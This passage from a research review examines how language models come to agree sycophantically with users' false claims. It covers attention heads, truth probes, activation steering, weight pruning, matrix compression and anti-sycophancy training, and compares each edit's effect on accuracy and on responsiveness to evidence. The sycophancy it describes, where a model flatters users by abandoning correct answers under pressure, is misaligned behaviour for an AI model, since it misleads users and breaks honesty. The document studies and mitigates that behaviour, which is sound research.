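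Silencing these heads left Gemma's accuracy on the true-or-false task stable, but it should have lowered it if the heads carry the model's judgement that a statement is false. Other heads may be able to replace them on that task, or these heads may matter mainly when a user is pressing for agreement. Pandey favours the second explanation and concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge. But the path-patching results show that the same heads also affect true-or-false answers, which fits the first explanation better.

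In another experiment, Pandey silenced every attention head and then restored the shared ones, starting with the most important. In Phi-4, restoring a single head produced agreement with the user in 41% of cases, compared with 1% in the intact model. This suggests the shared heads can contribute to agreement when the other heads are silenced. But a model with one active head is very different from a normal one, so the earlier silencing results are a better guide to what these heads usually do.

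### Opinions use some of the same heads in another direction

Pandey repeated the analysis with claims that have no correct answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza", and compared agreement with disagreement. Some of the most important heads were again the same. But the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual correctness, with an absolute cosine similarity below 0.14 in every model tested. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks also had little consistent effect on opinions, changing agreement by −6.5 to +3.5 percentage points across four models.

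This result makes sense if agreement and truth are separate properties. The opinion contrast compares agreeing with disagreeing on matters of opinion, where truth is not at issue. Pandey's factual contrast compares false claims with true ones before the model has agreed to anything, so the two contrasts have nothing in common and should give unrelated directions. The result supports the view that these heads do more than carry a single truth signal, but it does not show how a model represents deferring to a user about facts.

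A head can easily take part in two tasks without representing them in the same way. Suppose that a head adds 3 units along x when a statement is false, and 3 units along y when the model agrees with an opinion:

- falsehood: (3, 0)
- opinion: (0, 3)

Both outputs have a length of 3, so ranking heads by output size puts this head near the top for both tasks, and silencing it would remove both signals. But the cosine between the outputs is 0, and a probe that reads x would detect nothing in the opinion task. Two tasks can therefore share a head while using separate directions.

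Most heads' outputs for a user's error and an ordinary falsehood fall between these extremes. Among the 20 most important heads, the average cosine between the two outputs ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-8B to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 0.44, and only 7 of the 20 heads had a cosine above 0.5. The two directions in Llama's full residual stream had a cosine of 0.437, barely above the 0.38 that random relabelling could produce. So the two signals overlap clearly in Gemma but only weakly in Llama.

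### What Pandey's contrast can show

Chen and colleagues object that the heads Pandey identified probably reflect truthfulness rather than the user's opinion, because the method compares prompts containing wrong opinions with prompts containing right ones. Since both contain an opinion, a head that only carries the opinion to the last token could respond about equally to both and rank low.

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) avoided the same problem when they built a sycophancy probe for Llama-3.1-8B. They applied the probe only to the model's reply, because a probe applied to the user's claim could succeed just by detecting that the claim was false. Their non-sycophantic examples also included replies that agreed with a correct user, so the probe could not succeed by detecting agreement alone.

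The opposite effects of the two sets of heads support the objection. Silencing the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found reduces sycophancy, while silencing Pandey's heads usually increases it. The first set appears to bring in the user's answer, and the second to signal that something is wrong with it. Both studies include Llama-3.1-8B, so comparing the two lists of heads in that model would be a simple check.

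Given this objection, these heads should not be called the source of sycophancy. They still suggest that models process a user's false claim partly as they process any other falsehood, which is the "registered" half of Pandey's account.

It is harder to show that the model detects the error when it agrees with the user. Pandey's directions average over all prompts with a wrong opinion, regardless of the model's reply. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72% of the wrong opinions, and Llama-3.3-70B resisted 96.5%. The signal could come mainly from the cases where the model resisted, and be weak or absent when it agrees.

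Pandey also used the logit lens to compare prompts where the model resisted with prompts where it gave way. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups was largest at layer 19 of 26, then shrank by more than half before the output. Pandey reads this as a sign that the model first works out the right answer and then overrides it. But the gap measures only the difference between the groups, so it would also appear if the model leaned strongly toward the right answer when it resisted and never leaned that way when it gave way. In Llama-3.1-70B, the gap grew until the last layer.

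Qwen3-8B provides better evidence. It agreed with every wrong opinion, so its signal can't have come from cases where it resisted one. A probe trained to tell wrong users from right ones in this model still separated false statements from true ones with an AUROC of 0.85. So its activations distinguished true from false even though its replies did not. However, the model also scored at chance on the true-or-false task, where no user had stated an opinion. Its answers didn't reflect this information in either setting, so the failure is more general than a user's opinion overriding a correct answer.

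### Steering toward truth does not stop the model giving way

Genadi and colleagues compared a "truthful" direction with a sycophancy direction in Gemma-3-4B, using conversations in which the user doubts a correct answer. They took the truthful direction from an earlier method that steers selected attention heads. The sycophancy direction came from probes that distinguish replies that drop the correct answer from replies that keep it.

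Steering along the truthful direction and steering against sycophancy affected different behaviors. Truthful steering made both the first and the second answer more accurate, but the model was just as likely to change a correct answer after the user challenged it. Steering against sycophancy made those changes much less common and had little effect on accuracy.

The directions of the two probes were weakly related. Their average cosine for the same head was −0.22, and the probes shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads. A negative cosine is expected because one direction points toward true answers and the other toward replies that abandon them, but it would be −1 if the two were opposite ends of a single scale.

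These are ordinary cosines between fitted probes, which Ying and colleagues found unreliable, so the steering results are stronger evidence. They come from one small model, though. The truthful direction came from single questions and the sycophancy direction from conversations, so some of the difference between the two directions may reflect the format.

### How both results can be right

Pandey offers the type of probe as an explanation for the disagreement with Ying and colleagues. A fitted probe picks up features specific to its task as well as those the tasks share, whereas a difference in means captures mainly the shared features. Fitted probes could therefore transfer poorly even when the tasks share an underlying signal. But by Pandey's description of the method, the transfer scores of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models also came from fitted probes on the full residual stream, so the type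 of probe can't be the main reason.

Earlier work suggested that fitted probes are better for detecting a behaviour and differences in means are better for steering it. Bajwa and Poesio confirmed this for deception but found the reverse for sycophancy, which they attribute partly to the data.

Pandey attributes the limited overlap that Genadi and colleagues found to differences in prompt format, and says the new experiments avoid this by using identical templates for both tasks. The wording is the same within each task, but the question in one is "Am I correct?" and in the other is whether a statement is true or false, so format could still affect the comparison.

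The timing of the measurement is a more convincing explanation. Pandey reads the activations at the end of the prompt, when the model has seen the claim about Sydney but has not replied. The two groups differ at that point in whether the user's claim is true, so a probe trained on them should also work on isolated statements, and in most of the models tested it did. Ying and colleagues average the activations over the reply, after the model has either switched to the user's answer or kept its own. Their groups differ in whether the reply departs from the answer the model would otherwise give.

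A model could therefore represent the user's claim that "the capital is Sydney" as an ordinary falsehood, but represent its own agreement differently. While the model replies, its activations also have to encode its answer, and perhaps that the answer came from the user. Post-training may contribute to the separation, because Ying and colleagues found that truth probes transferred better to sycophancy in pretrained models.

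The studies also select different cases. Ying and colleagues include only replies in which the model agreed with a wrong opinion, while Pandey includes every wrong opinion, whether or not the model agreed. If the "this is false" signal is strong when the model disagrees and weak when it agrees, Pandey's probes would transfer well and Ying and colleagues' probes would not, even if both read the activations at the same moment.

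Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by applying a probe for ordinary truth to the sycophantic examples from Ying and colleagues, first at the end of the user's message and then at each token of the reply. If the probe detected the false claim in the message but failed during the reply, the model would have represented the user's error as false and its own reply differently. If the probe failed from the start, the model would not have represented the error as an ordinary falsehood in the cases where it agreed with the user. The prompts would have to state the user's answer as a full sentence, because a truth probe may not classify "the answer is (D)" as it would a claim about the world.

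The evidence so far favours a partial connection between sycophancy and the model's representation of truth. Models appear to use part of their general representation of truth to detect a user's mistake, and in most of the models tested, this helps them avoid agreeing with it. Whether a model agrees also depends on signals that a truth probe does not capture. A monitor trained only on ordinary falsehoods would therefore miss much sycophantic agreement, and an intervention that weakened everything labelled "sycophancy" could remove the signal that helps the model avoid agreeing.

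## Reducing sycophancy by editing activations or weights, and what happens to accuracy

An edit that only stopped a user's opinion from overriding the model's answer would pass all four checks set out at the start. The model would stay accurate on neutral prompts, keep agreeing with true claims, keep a truth signal that a probe trained before the edit can read, and still change its answer when given good evidence. Researchers have tried many edits, from adding a vector to the activations to shrinking part of a weight matrix. Most reduce sycophancy, but few studies ran more than one or two of the checks.

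### Contrastive steering of Llama 2

The usual baseline is contrastive activation addition, which Nina Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky) and colleagues introduced for Llama 2 in 2023. It steers the model along a difference-in-means direction computed from pairs of texts that give a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic answer to the same question.

An early experiment with the pretrained Llama-2-7B used a vector derived from 5,000 pairs in which a fictional user described their views and the answer either matched them or didn't. Subtracting the vector at layer 29 of 32 made the model more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and adding it made the model less truthful. Because the pairs mostly concerned matters of opinion, the results suggested that sycophancy and honesty share some structure inside a model.

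By the first check, however, this result is evidence that the vector is not selective. TruthfulQA questions contain no user opinion, so an edit that affected only the override should not have changed the answers. The vector must affect something more general, which may not be honesty. When asked where fortune cookies originated, the model named China with the vector added and called the origin a mystery with it subtracted. The second answer scores better on the benchmark because the true origin is unclear. Subtracting the vector could therefore raise the score just by making the model more hesitant about familiar claims.

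Contrastive steering is also hard to control. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retested it on three newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The rank correlation between steering strength and the intended effect averaged −0.12, where 1 would mean that every increase in strength worked as intended. On one dataset, Gemma-2-9B gave the honest answer 75.9% of the time at a strength of 80, 74.1% at 120 and 0.9% at 180. At 180, 45.0% of its replies were sycophantic, and more than half were some third answer or a refusal.

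Their alternative takes the main directions along which sycophantic and honest activations differ, and scales the activations instead of adding a vector:

h′ = μ + β² × (part of h − μ within those directions) + β × (the rest)

Here μ is an average over the training pairs. Values of β above 1 made the models more honest, and the rank correlation rose to 0.92. The largest reduction in sycophancy averaged 15.4 points, only slightly more than the 13.2 points for contrastive steering, so the main gain is predictability. Part of the effect may have little to do with sycophancy. Layers in these models normalise their input, so enlarging the whole residual stream mostly reduces the relative contribution of later layers. Chen, Feng and colleagues make no claim about the mechanism. They warn that too much correction could make a model reject valid opinions, but they score only cases where the user's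 suggestion differs from the model's own answer.

### Steering a few attention heads

Genadi and colleagues compared steering in the residual stream, the attention heads and the MLP layers (which process each token's vector separately). Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B answered TruthfulQA questions in their own words. The user then replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model answered again. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became wrong.

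Their probes for dropped answers reached 99.6% accuracy on Gemma's residual stream at layer 15 and 97.3% on its MLP outputs around layer 10. Only a small group of attention heads in the middle layers gave high accuracy. Some of this accuracy may come from wording, since Gemma's sycophantic replies often begin with an apology.

The researchers then steered the model against each probe's direction. For comparison, they tried random directions and a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not agree blindly.

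| Change | Gemma: sycophancy rate | Gemma: accuracy, first → second answer | Llama: sycophancy rate | Llama: accuracy, first → second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 52.4% → 42.6% | 51.7% | 51.8% → 37.2% |
| System prompt | 40.7% | 62.8% → 48.1% | 37.5% | 58.5% → 48.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 50.0% → 42.7% | 42.7% | 54.2% → 39.0% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 54.8% → 53.6% | 25.0% | 51.2% → 49.3% |
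| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 50.0% → 39.6% | 44.4% | 53.8% → 39.8% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 51.8% → 46.9% | 44.2% | 52.4% → 39.0% |

Steering the attention heads reduced sycophancy most in both models and left first answers about as accurate as before. In Llama, steering the MLP or the residual stream worked no better than steering the heads in a random direction, even though the probes there had been accurate. Steering several MLP layers at once often produced incoherent or repetitive text, and steering four lowered Llama's first-answer accuracy to 41.5%.

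Genadi and colleagues attribute the advantage of steering attention heads to the heads' role in moving information between tokens, which lets steering interrupt the flow of information from the user's doubt to the new answer. The residual stream carries everything the model is computing at that point, so steering there is more likely to disturb other computations.

The attention patterns fit this explanation. The researchers compared the 32 attention heads in Gemma whose probes were most accurate with the 32 whose probes were least accurate. While the model wrote its second answer, the first group attended mostly to the user's disagreement and the model's own apology at the end of the conversation, and the second group spread its attention more evenly. This is a correlation, but Gupta and colleagues' experiment blocking attention to the user's challenge suggests that this attention plays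 a causal role.

Steering could preserve a correct answer even when it did not remove the apology. In one example, Gemma had correctly said that the T-Rex lived closer in time to humans than to the Stegosaurus. When the user challenged this, the steered model apologised and told the user they were right to question it, but repeated the correct answer.

The effect in Gemma may be due to chance, though. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, about a fifth of TruthfulQA. If so, Gemma dropped 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference too small to rely on. Llama dropped 44 of 85 without steering and 21 of 84 with it, which is a much clearer difference.

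By the same counts, Llama's second answers improved because steering preserved 22 more correct answers, although it led to two fewer corrections of wrong ones. Gemma's improved because steering preserved eight more correct answers and led to ten more corrections. Steering against sycophancy therefore did not make either model noticeably less likely to correct its mistakes, which is encouraging for the fourth check. But the user expressed doubt without giving evidence, and the study did not test how the steered models respond when the user gives some.

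The gains were smaller on other benchmarks. Sycophancy in Gemma fell from 52.0% to 44.4% on MMLU and from 52.4% to 51.5% on ARC, a set of science questions. In Llama, it fell from 63.9% to 58.8% on MMLU and from 53.4% to 46.7% on ARC. The system prompt alone reduced Llama's sycophancy on MMLU to 58.3%, slightly lower than steering did.

### Choosing heads by their effect on the answer

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *CAUSM*, a method whose name refers to causally motivated sycophancy mitigation, look for the relevant heads without training a probe for each one. They give the heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat adjustable weights, and train only those weights to minimise

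loss + γ × |loss with the original user preference − loss with an altered one|

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the correct answer, and γ sets the importance of the second term. The method searches for the wording of the altered preference that changes the loss most. A head that passes the user's preference on to the answer makes the two losses differ, so training adjusts the head's weight. The researchers then either remove the heads identified this way or adjust each head's activations by subtracting part of the difference between their values under the two preferences.

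They tested the model on TruthfulQA with four wordings, in which the user weakly endorsed or doubted either the right answer or a wrong one. Average accuracy rose from 40.2% to 47.2% when they removed ten heads and to 48.1% when they subtracted the difference. With the wording that reduced accuracy most, it rose from 23.2% to 31.0% and 32.5%, respectively. Applying the contrastive steering direction to the chosen heads gave an average of 47.8%, nearly as good as the method's own direction. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the right heads, which agrees with the results of Genadi and colleagues.

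Two of the wordings pointed the model toward the truth, so this study could have run the second check, but it reports only the average and minimum accuracy, which could hide a loss where the user was right. If the four wordings count equally, average accuracy on the three easier ones rose from 45.8% to 53.3%, so any such loss was smaller than the gains elsewhere. The benchmarks all include user preferences, so they don't measure accuracy on neutral prompts. Subtracting the difference raised accuracy by one point more than removing heads did, but it altered the model's next-word predictions more than twice as much.

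### One weight matrix

Noël, who traces sycophancy in ten of eleven models from six families to a single MLP weight matrix, edits that matrix directly. Any such matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts, called its singular value decomposition:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the input lies along a direction v, multiplies that amount by a singular value σ, and outputs the result along a direction u. The one or few parts with the largest singular values make up the dominant singular subspace. Compressing that subspace means reducing its singular values. For example, if σ₁ is 10, σ₂ is 1, and the input has one unit along each v, the output is 10 units along u₁ and 1 along u₂. Halving σ₁ changes these to 5 and 1.

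Compression lowered the sycophancy rate by 31 to 77 percentage points. Amplifying the same subspace raised sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral inputs. The eleventh model, Mistral-7B-v0.3, did not respond to the edit, as Noël had predicted because its singular values were less concentrated.

Noël's companion paper, *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, describes how to choose the layer from the weights alone, without any examples of sycophancy. The method calculates a signal-to-noise ratio from each layer's singular values. To be safe, the change should be much smaller than one divided by this ratio. Stronger compression harms the model's other abilities, and the harm does not grow in proportion to the edit. In the small model Gemma-4-E2B, however, an edit of suitable strength both reduced sycophancy and improved reasoning.

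If the test offered two options, damage to the model can't by itself explain the largest reduction. A broken model choosing at random would still side with the user half the time, but a drop of 77 points leaves at most 23%. A general tendency to disagree would produce the same drop, and only the second check, agreement with true claims, could rule this out. The subspace also probably affects more than sycophancy, because it is the part of the matrix that amplifies its input most and it acts on every prompt, with or without a user opinion. The loss of other abilities under strong compression is consistent with this.

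This result appears to conflict with Sun and colleagues, who undid little persuasion by restoring MLP outputs, but the two experiments may measure different things. Suppose an MLP layer adds (5, 2) to the residual stream under a neutral prompt and (5, 3) when the user states an opinion. Patching the neutral output into the second run changes only the 3 to a 2. Compressing the matrix can also shrink the 5, whose effect patching can't test because it is the same in both runs. The matrix could therefore supply something on every prompt that sycophancy depends on, while attention heads carry the user's particular opinion.

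Redundancy, which Jain and colleagues inferred for their persona directions, is a less complete explanation. It would explain why researchers can induce sycophancy at many points in a network, but not why weakening one matrix removes so much of it. A direct test would be to compress the matrix and check whether the opinion heads still bring the user's answer to the last token. The exception is also informative because patching opinion heads did reduce sycophancy in a Mistral-7B model, so the route through the heads may be the more general one.

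### A thousand weights, or a difference between two models

To choose the 1,000 weights they pruned, Shapira and colleagues estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would raise the loss on a sycophantic reply, using

−w × (change in loss per unit change in w)

A high score means the reply depends on that weight. They averaged this score over 512 replies in which the model had given in to the user. They then protected the weights that mattered most for neutral questions and ordinary instructions, and pruned the highest-scoring of the rest, about one in ten million.

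This edit did well on the first check, as reading, factual recall and programming stayed close to their original levels. The models could still learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context. The reduction in sycophancy carried over to new questions, new wordings and other kinds of pressure more reliably than with steering vectors. However, the edit failed the fourth check because the models then responded less to reliable sources, as described earlier.

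*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes two copies of a model in small training runs, one to show a behaviour and the other to show its opposite, then subtracts one copy's weight changes from the other's. The subtraction should cancel what the two runs have in common, such as the format of the examples. The resulting direction can modify sycophancy, and it often generalises further than activation steering.

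### When the edited model disagrees too much

Steering against sycophancy can reduce agreement with true statements most when the model is rarely sycophantic to begin with. Buchan tested the same steering direction in Llama-3-8B under three framings. The model gave sycophantic agreement 93% of the time under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% when the prompt was framed for an expert. Steering reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 3% under the casual framing and by 30% under the neutral one. Leaving the vector on for every conversation would therefore make the model reject true claims even where it was rarely sycophantic.

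Steering can also stop a model from correcting its own mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* steered Qwen3-4B at layer 18 after the user had asked "Are you sure?". The share of correct answers the model dropped fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Random directions of the same size had no systematic effect. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, c the correction rate and k the rate of dropping correct answers, then

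change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

If a is 66%, about the model's accuracy on MMLU, the challenge raises accuracy by 0.7 points without steering and 0.5 points with it. So eliminating sycophancy did not improve accuracy.

The study then tried steering only when the model's first answer was probably right. A perfect gate, which steered only when that answer was actually right, would have gained 6.9 points. The best realistic gate gained 0.4, although the gates predicted correctness with an AUROC of up to 0.81. In these tests, the model mostly had to give its new answer immediately, without reasoning first. Steering might be more selective with longer replies, because dropping right answers and correcting wrong ones no longer shared a detectable signal in those replies.

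Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested the fourth check directly. If a model's first answer was right, the user insisted on a wrong one. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. For each of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers calculated the average shift in activations under pressure and under evidence. The two average shifts pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84, and many of the same MLP neurons and attention heads contributed most to both.

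The similarity may overstate how much the two behaviours share. Both shifts come from comparing a conversation that has a second user message with one that doesn't, so both contain whatever a second message adds. As with the personas of Jain and colleagues, subtracting a common baseline can give two unrelated shifts a cosine of 0.5. *Room to Reconsider* found a similar problem in its own data, and withdrew a cosine of 0.785 between two such directions after shuffled labels gave values between 0.6 and 0.9. Comparing pressure with a neutral second message of similar length would be a fairer test.

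Ma and colleagues also tried to separate yielding to pressure from updating on evidence by removing from each behaviour's direction the part that lay along the other's. They called a setting selective if yielding did not rise and updating improved both when the evidence came as a reference note and when it came as the user's own claim. On TruthfulQA, 10 of 36 settings were selective after this step, up from 5. The best setting in Llama-3.1-8B steered attention heads, reducing yielding by 9.4 points and raising updating by 4.5 points for reference notes and 1.5 for user claims. The best setting in Gemma-3-4B used the original directions, reducing yielding by 10.3 points and raising updating by 6.2 points for reference notes and 9.9 for user claims. Qwen3-8B hardly changed. These are the best results from a search over many settings, so some of the gain is probably luck, but they show that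 steering against pressure doesn't always make a model ignore evidence.

A prompting method also suggests that sycophancy and truthfulness can be separated. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had six models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Sycophancy fell to near zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. Telling them not to be sycophantic helped less and sometimes backfired. The models apparently had enough information to distinguish pressure from evidence, but needed an extra reasoning step to use it.

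### Results on the four checks

The table collects the main results. A dash means that a study's main findings don't cover that check.

| Edit | Sycophancy | Accuracy on neutral prompts | Agreement with true claims | Response to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genadi and colleagues: heads, Llama-3.2-3B | 51.7% → 25.0% | 51.8% → 51.2% | – | – |
| Li, Tang and colleagues: heads, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy under the worst wording 23.2% → 32.5% | – | Included only in an average | – |
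| Noël: one matrix, ten models | Down 31 to 77 points | Other abilities suffer at high doses | – | – |
| Shapira and colleagues: 1,000 weights, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.4% → 37.5% | Close to original on general tasks | – | Weaker |
| Buchan: one vector, Llama-3-8B | Down 89% on seven topics | – | Down 3% to 30%, depending on topic and framing | – |
| *Room to Reconsider*: one vector, Qwen3-4B | 6.1% → 0.0% | First answers precede the edit | – | Unprompted corrections 13.8% → 1.5% |
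| Ma and colleagues: best setting, Llama-3.1-8B | Down 9.4 points | – | – | Up 1.5 to 4.5 points |

The table has no column for the third check, whether a truth probe trained before the edit still works afterward, because none of these findings includes it. The steering experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues, which changed false agreement while leaving true agreement mostly unchanged, also omit this check, as do the two-vector steering of facts and opinions and the ablation of opinion heads.

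For steering, the layer at which researchers apply the probe matters a great deal. Let p be the direction of a linear truth probe and αw the steering vector. At the steered layer, the probe's score for any activation h becomes

(h + αw) · p = h · p + αw · p

The last term is the same for every example, so steering shifts all the scores equally and leaves their ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Layers before the edit don't change when the model processes the same text. A probe at the edited layer or an earlier one would therefore pass the check even if steering had badly disrupted the use of truth in later layers. The probe has to read the layers after the edit, both on prompts where the user is wrong and on prompts where the user is right.

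## What training against sycophancy changes inside the model

Steering doesn't change a model's weights, and pruning changes very few of them. Training can change weights in every layer, including those that help the model represent whether a claim is true. A model that has learned to disagree with its users may have a weaker override of what it represents as true, a different representation of truth, or both, and we can't tell which from its replies.

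### What ordinary post-training does

Researchers usually train against sycophancy in assistant models that ordinary post-training has already shaped. Ying and colleagues compared pretrained Llama models with their post-trained versions. They trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, then applied them to sycophantic agreement. The probes' AUROC was 0.74 in both the 70B and 8B pretrained models. After post-training, it fell to 0.62 in the 70B model and 0.59 in the 8B model. The directions for truth and for sycophancy also became less alike, and Qwen models changed in a similar way.

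Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic. Perhaps a model is more likely to give a sycophantic reply once it no longer represents that reply as an ordinary falsehood. But the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. The researchers did not restore the earlier geometry to see whether sycophancy fell, and even in the pretrained models the probes missed much of the sycophancy.

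The explanation also assumes that post-training makes a model defer more in this kind of test, where the user's opinion comes with the question. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, give reason to doubt that. They ran 13 checkpoints from five model families, from the pretrained model to the released one, on multiple-choice questions with and without a claim about the answer. They measured separately how firmly a model held its answer and how far the claim moved it:

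gap = log-probability of the model's own answer − log-probability of the claimed answer

push = gap without the claim − gap with the claim

A model can switch to the claimed answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a claim has a push of 2 on both a pretrained model and its post-trained version, but the original gap is 1 in the pretrained model and 5 in the post-trained one. The pretrained model switches and the post-trained model keeps its answer, although the claim moved both equally far.

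Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by about 2 to 20, while accuracy mostly changed by a few points. As a result, post-trained models switched answers less often than pretrained ones when the claim came with the question. The pretrained models already gave a professor's claim more weight than an unreliable stranger's, and in 196 of 200 comparisons the post-trained model ranked two kinds of claim in the same order as its pretrained version. After post-training, the push from a user's or professor's claim grew in three model families but stayed about the same in Llama-3.1-8B.

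That is one of the models in which Ying and colleagues found the geometry had changed. Its truth probes became worse at detecting sycophancy, but the user's influence on its answers hardly changed, so the new geometry looks more like something that accompanies this form of sycophancy than a cause of it. However, Ying and colleagues used different prompts, which gave the users long expert biographies.

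Post-training had a clearer effect on conversations. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their answers. The released post-trained models dropped more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. If the user named another option in that second message, these models switched to it on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came with the question. The difference between pretrained and post-trained models may not hold in every case, because Yao and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller pretrained models dropped their answers about half the time when the user challenged them without naming another option. Ying and colleagues did not test sycophancy in conversations like these, so a changed representation of truth could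 still contribute to it.

Very little training is enough to make a pretrained model defer to users in a chat. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a misleading suggestion. In chat format, the model then followed wrong suggestions at least as often as one fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. Fine-tuning on 200 coding examples had nearly the same effect, as did adding a single direction to the pretrained model's activations. With that direction added, the model followed 87% of wrong suggestions on a test set, compared with 78% for the fully fine-tuned model.

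The pretrained model already had the attention heads for following suggestions, and learning the assistant format seems to be enough to activate them in that format. Part of the apparent increase in sycophancy after post-training comes from the test, because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in chat format and so have few correct answers that a suggestion could change. In plain text, which both pretrained and post-trained models can handle, post-training reduced sycophancy in four of six models and raised it in one.

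Gupta and colleagues also found that the last stage of post-training, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, strengthened the effect of misleading suggestions in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, they swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage. This moved each version 61% to 73% of the way to the other's susceptibility, so most of the increase operates through changes in where these layers attend. A change in how the model represents truth could still influence that attention, but the experiment provides no evidence that it does.

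### Whether the error signal stays when sycophancy falls

Pandey used a natural experiment to compare Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, which share the same pretrained weights but differ in their post-training. Agreement with wrong opinions fell from 39% in the older model to 3.5% in the newer one. In the older model, 57 of the 72 most important heads for sycophancy were also among the 72 most important for ordinary falsehoods, compared with 51 of 72 in the newer model. Removing the "sycophancy direction", which mainly signals that the user is wrong, raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one.

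Pandey concludes that the new post-training weakened the path to agreement and left error detection in place. The figures suggest that it both weakened that path and made the model rely more on its own detection of the user's mistake. Without the error-signal direction, the older model would agree about 49.5% of the time and the newer one about 30.5%, a gap of 19 points. The gap between the intact models is 35.5 points, so by this rough accounting, about half of the improvement depends on the error signal.

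The share of common heads is weaker evidence. It measures the overlap between two tasks within one model, so it doesn't show that the newer model uses the same heads as the older one. Pandey found similar stability between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version with further preference training. The correlation between the two tasks' head rankings went from 0.846 to 0.848, even though sycophancy rose 3.6-fold. Both measures of overlap barely changed, whether sycophancy fell tenfold or more than tripled, so they may not capture what training changed.

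Pandey's second test is better controlled. It used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The 1,000 pairs came from trivia questions. The preferred reply corrected the user when they were wrong and agreed when they were right, so that the model would not learn to contradict everyone. A sham version used the same prompts but chose the preferred reply at random. If training of any kind disturbed the error signal, the sham version should have disturbed it too.

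Pandey measured the signal by training a probe to distinguish users who are wrong from users who are right, then testing it on isolated true and false statements. The last three columns show the probe's AUROC.

| Model | Agreement with wrong opinions | Before training | After training against sycophancy | After sham training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28% → 2% | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
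| Gemma-2-2B | 52% → 28% | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

Pandey had decided in advance to treat changes of up to 0.05 as negligible, and both models stayed within that margin. A model can therefore agree with false claims far less often while its activations still separate true from false about as well as before. This is the most direct evidence so far that reducing sycophancy doesn't require a model to learn a new representation of truth.

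This result has several limits. Gemma's probe scored only 0.174 above chance before training, so a loss of 0.026 is about 15% of its signal, and the margin would have allowed a loss of 29%. Pandey read this signal at layer 14, although a similar probe at layer 22 scored 0.83 in the untrained model. The held-out set covered only 50 questions. If each came with one wrong opinion, Mistral's sycophantic replies fell from 14 to 1 and Gemma's from 26 to 14.

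Pandey also does not specify whether the probe was fitted once, before training, or again in each trained model. If it was refitted, the signal could have moved. The training data rewarded agreement with users who were right, but Pandey does not report how often the trained models still agreed with them.

Another of Pandey's results suggests that the training did change how the models use truth. Before training, removing the sycophancy direction from Mistral slightly widened what Pandey calls the lying gap, presumably the difference in how the model responds to true and false statements. After training, removing it narrowed the gap by 18% in Mistral and 54% in Gemma, though Pandey gives no comparable figure for Gemma before training. When the trained models judge isolated statements, they appear to rely more on a signal they also use to resist a user. A probe could read that signal equally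 well before and after training, even if the models came to rely on it more.

Pandey warns that this kind of training may be fragile, because some prompts could restore the path to agreement. The tests covered only open-weight models and did not include such prompts, further fine-tuning or multi-turn conversations. Results from Llama-3.3-70B, the closest of these models to the leading commercial assistants, don't show whether the error signal also survives in those assistants.

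### Training only the heads involved

If a few components cause most of the deference, training could change only those. Wei Chen and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as supervised pinpoint tuning. They used path patching to find the attention heads that most influenced sycophantic replies, then fine-tuned only those heads. According to the summary in *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), about 4% of heads had a significant influence, and tuning them worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning with roughly one-eightieth of the parameters. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) describes the result more favourably, saying that the method reduced sycophancy more than full fine-tuning did and preserved the model's general abilities.

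*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the method and selected 32 of a model's 576 heads. Setting these heads to zero left a sycophantic fraction of 0.43, compared with 0.59 for 32 random heads. The selected heads therefore contribute to sycophancy, but much of it remained without them. Tuning the heads appears to have reduced sycophancy more, from 0.24 to 0.03 on a true-or-false test. The two measures may not be directly comparable, but if they are, training both switched off a harmful pathway and taught these heads to counteract deference that arises elsewhere in the model.

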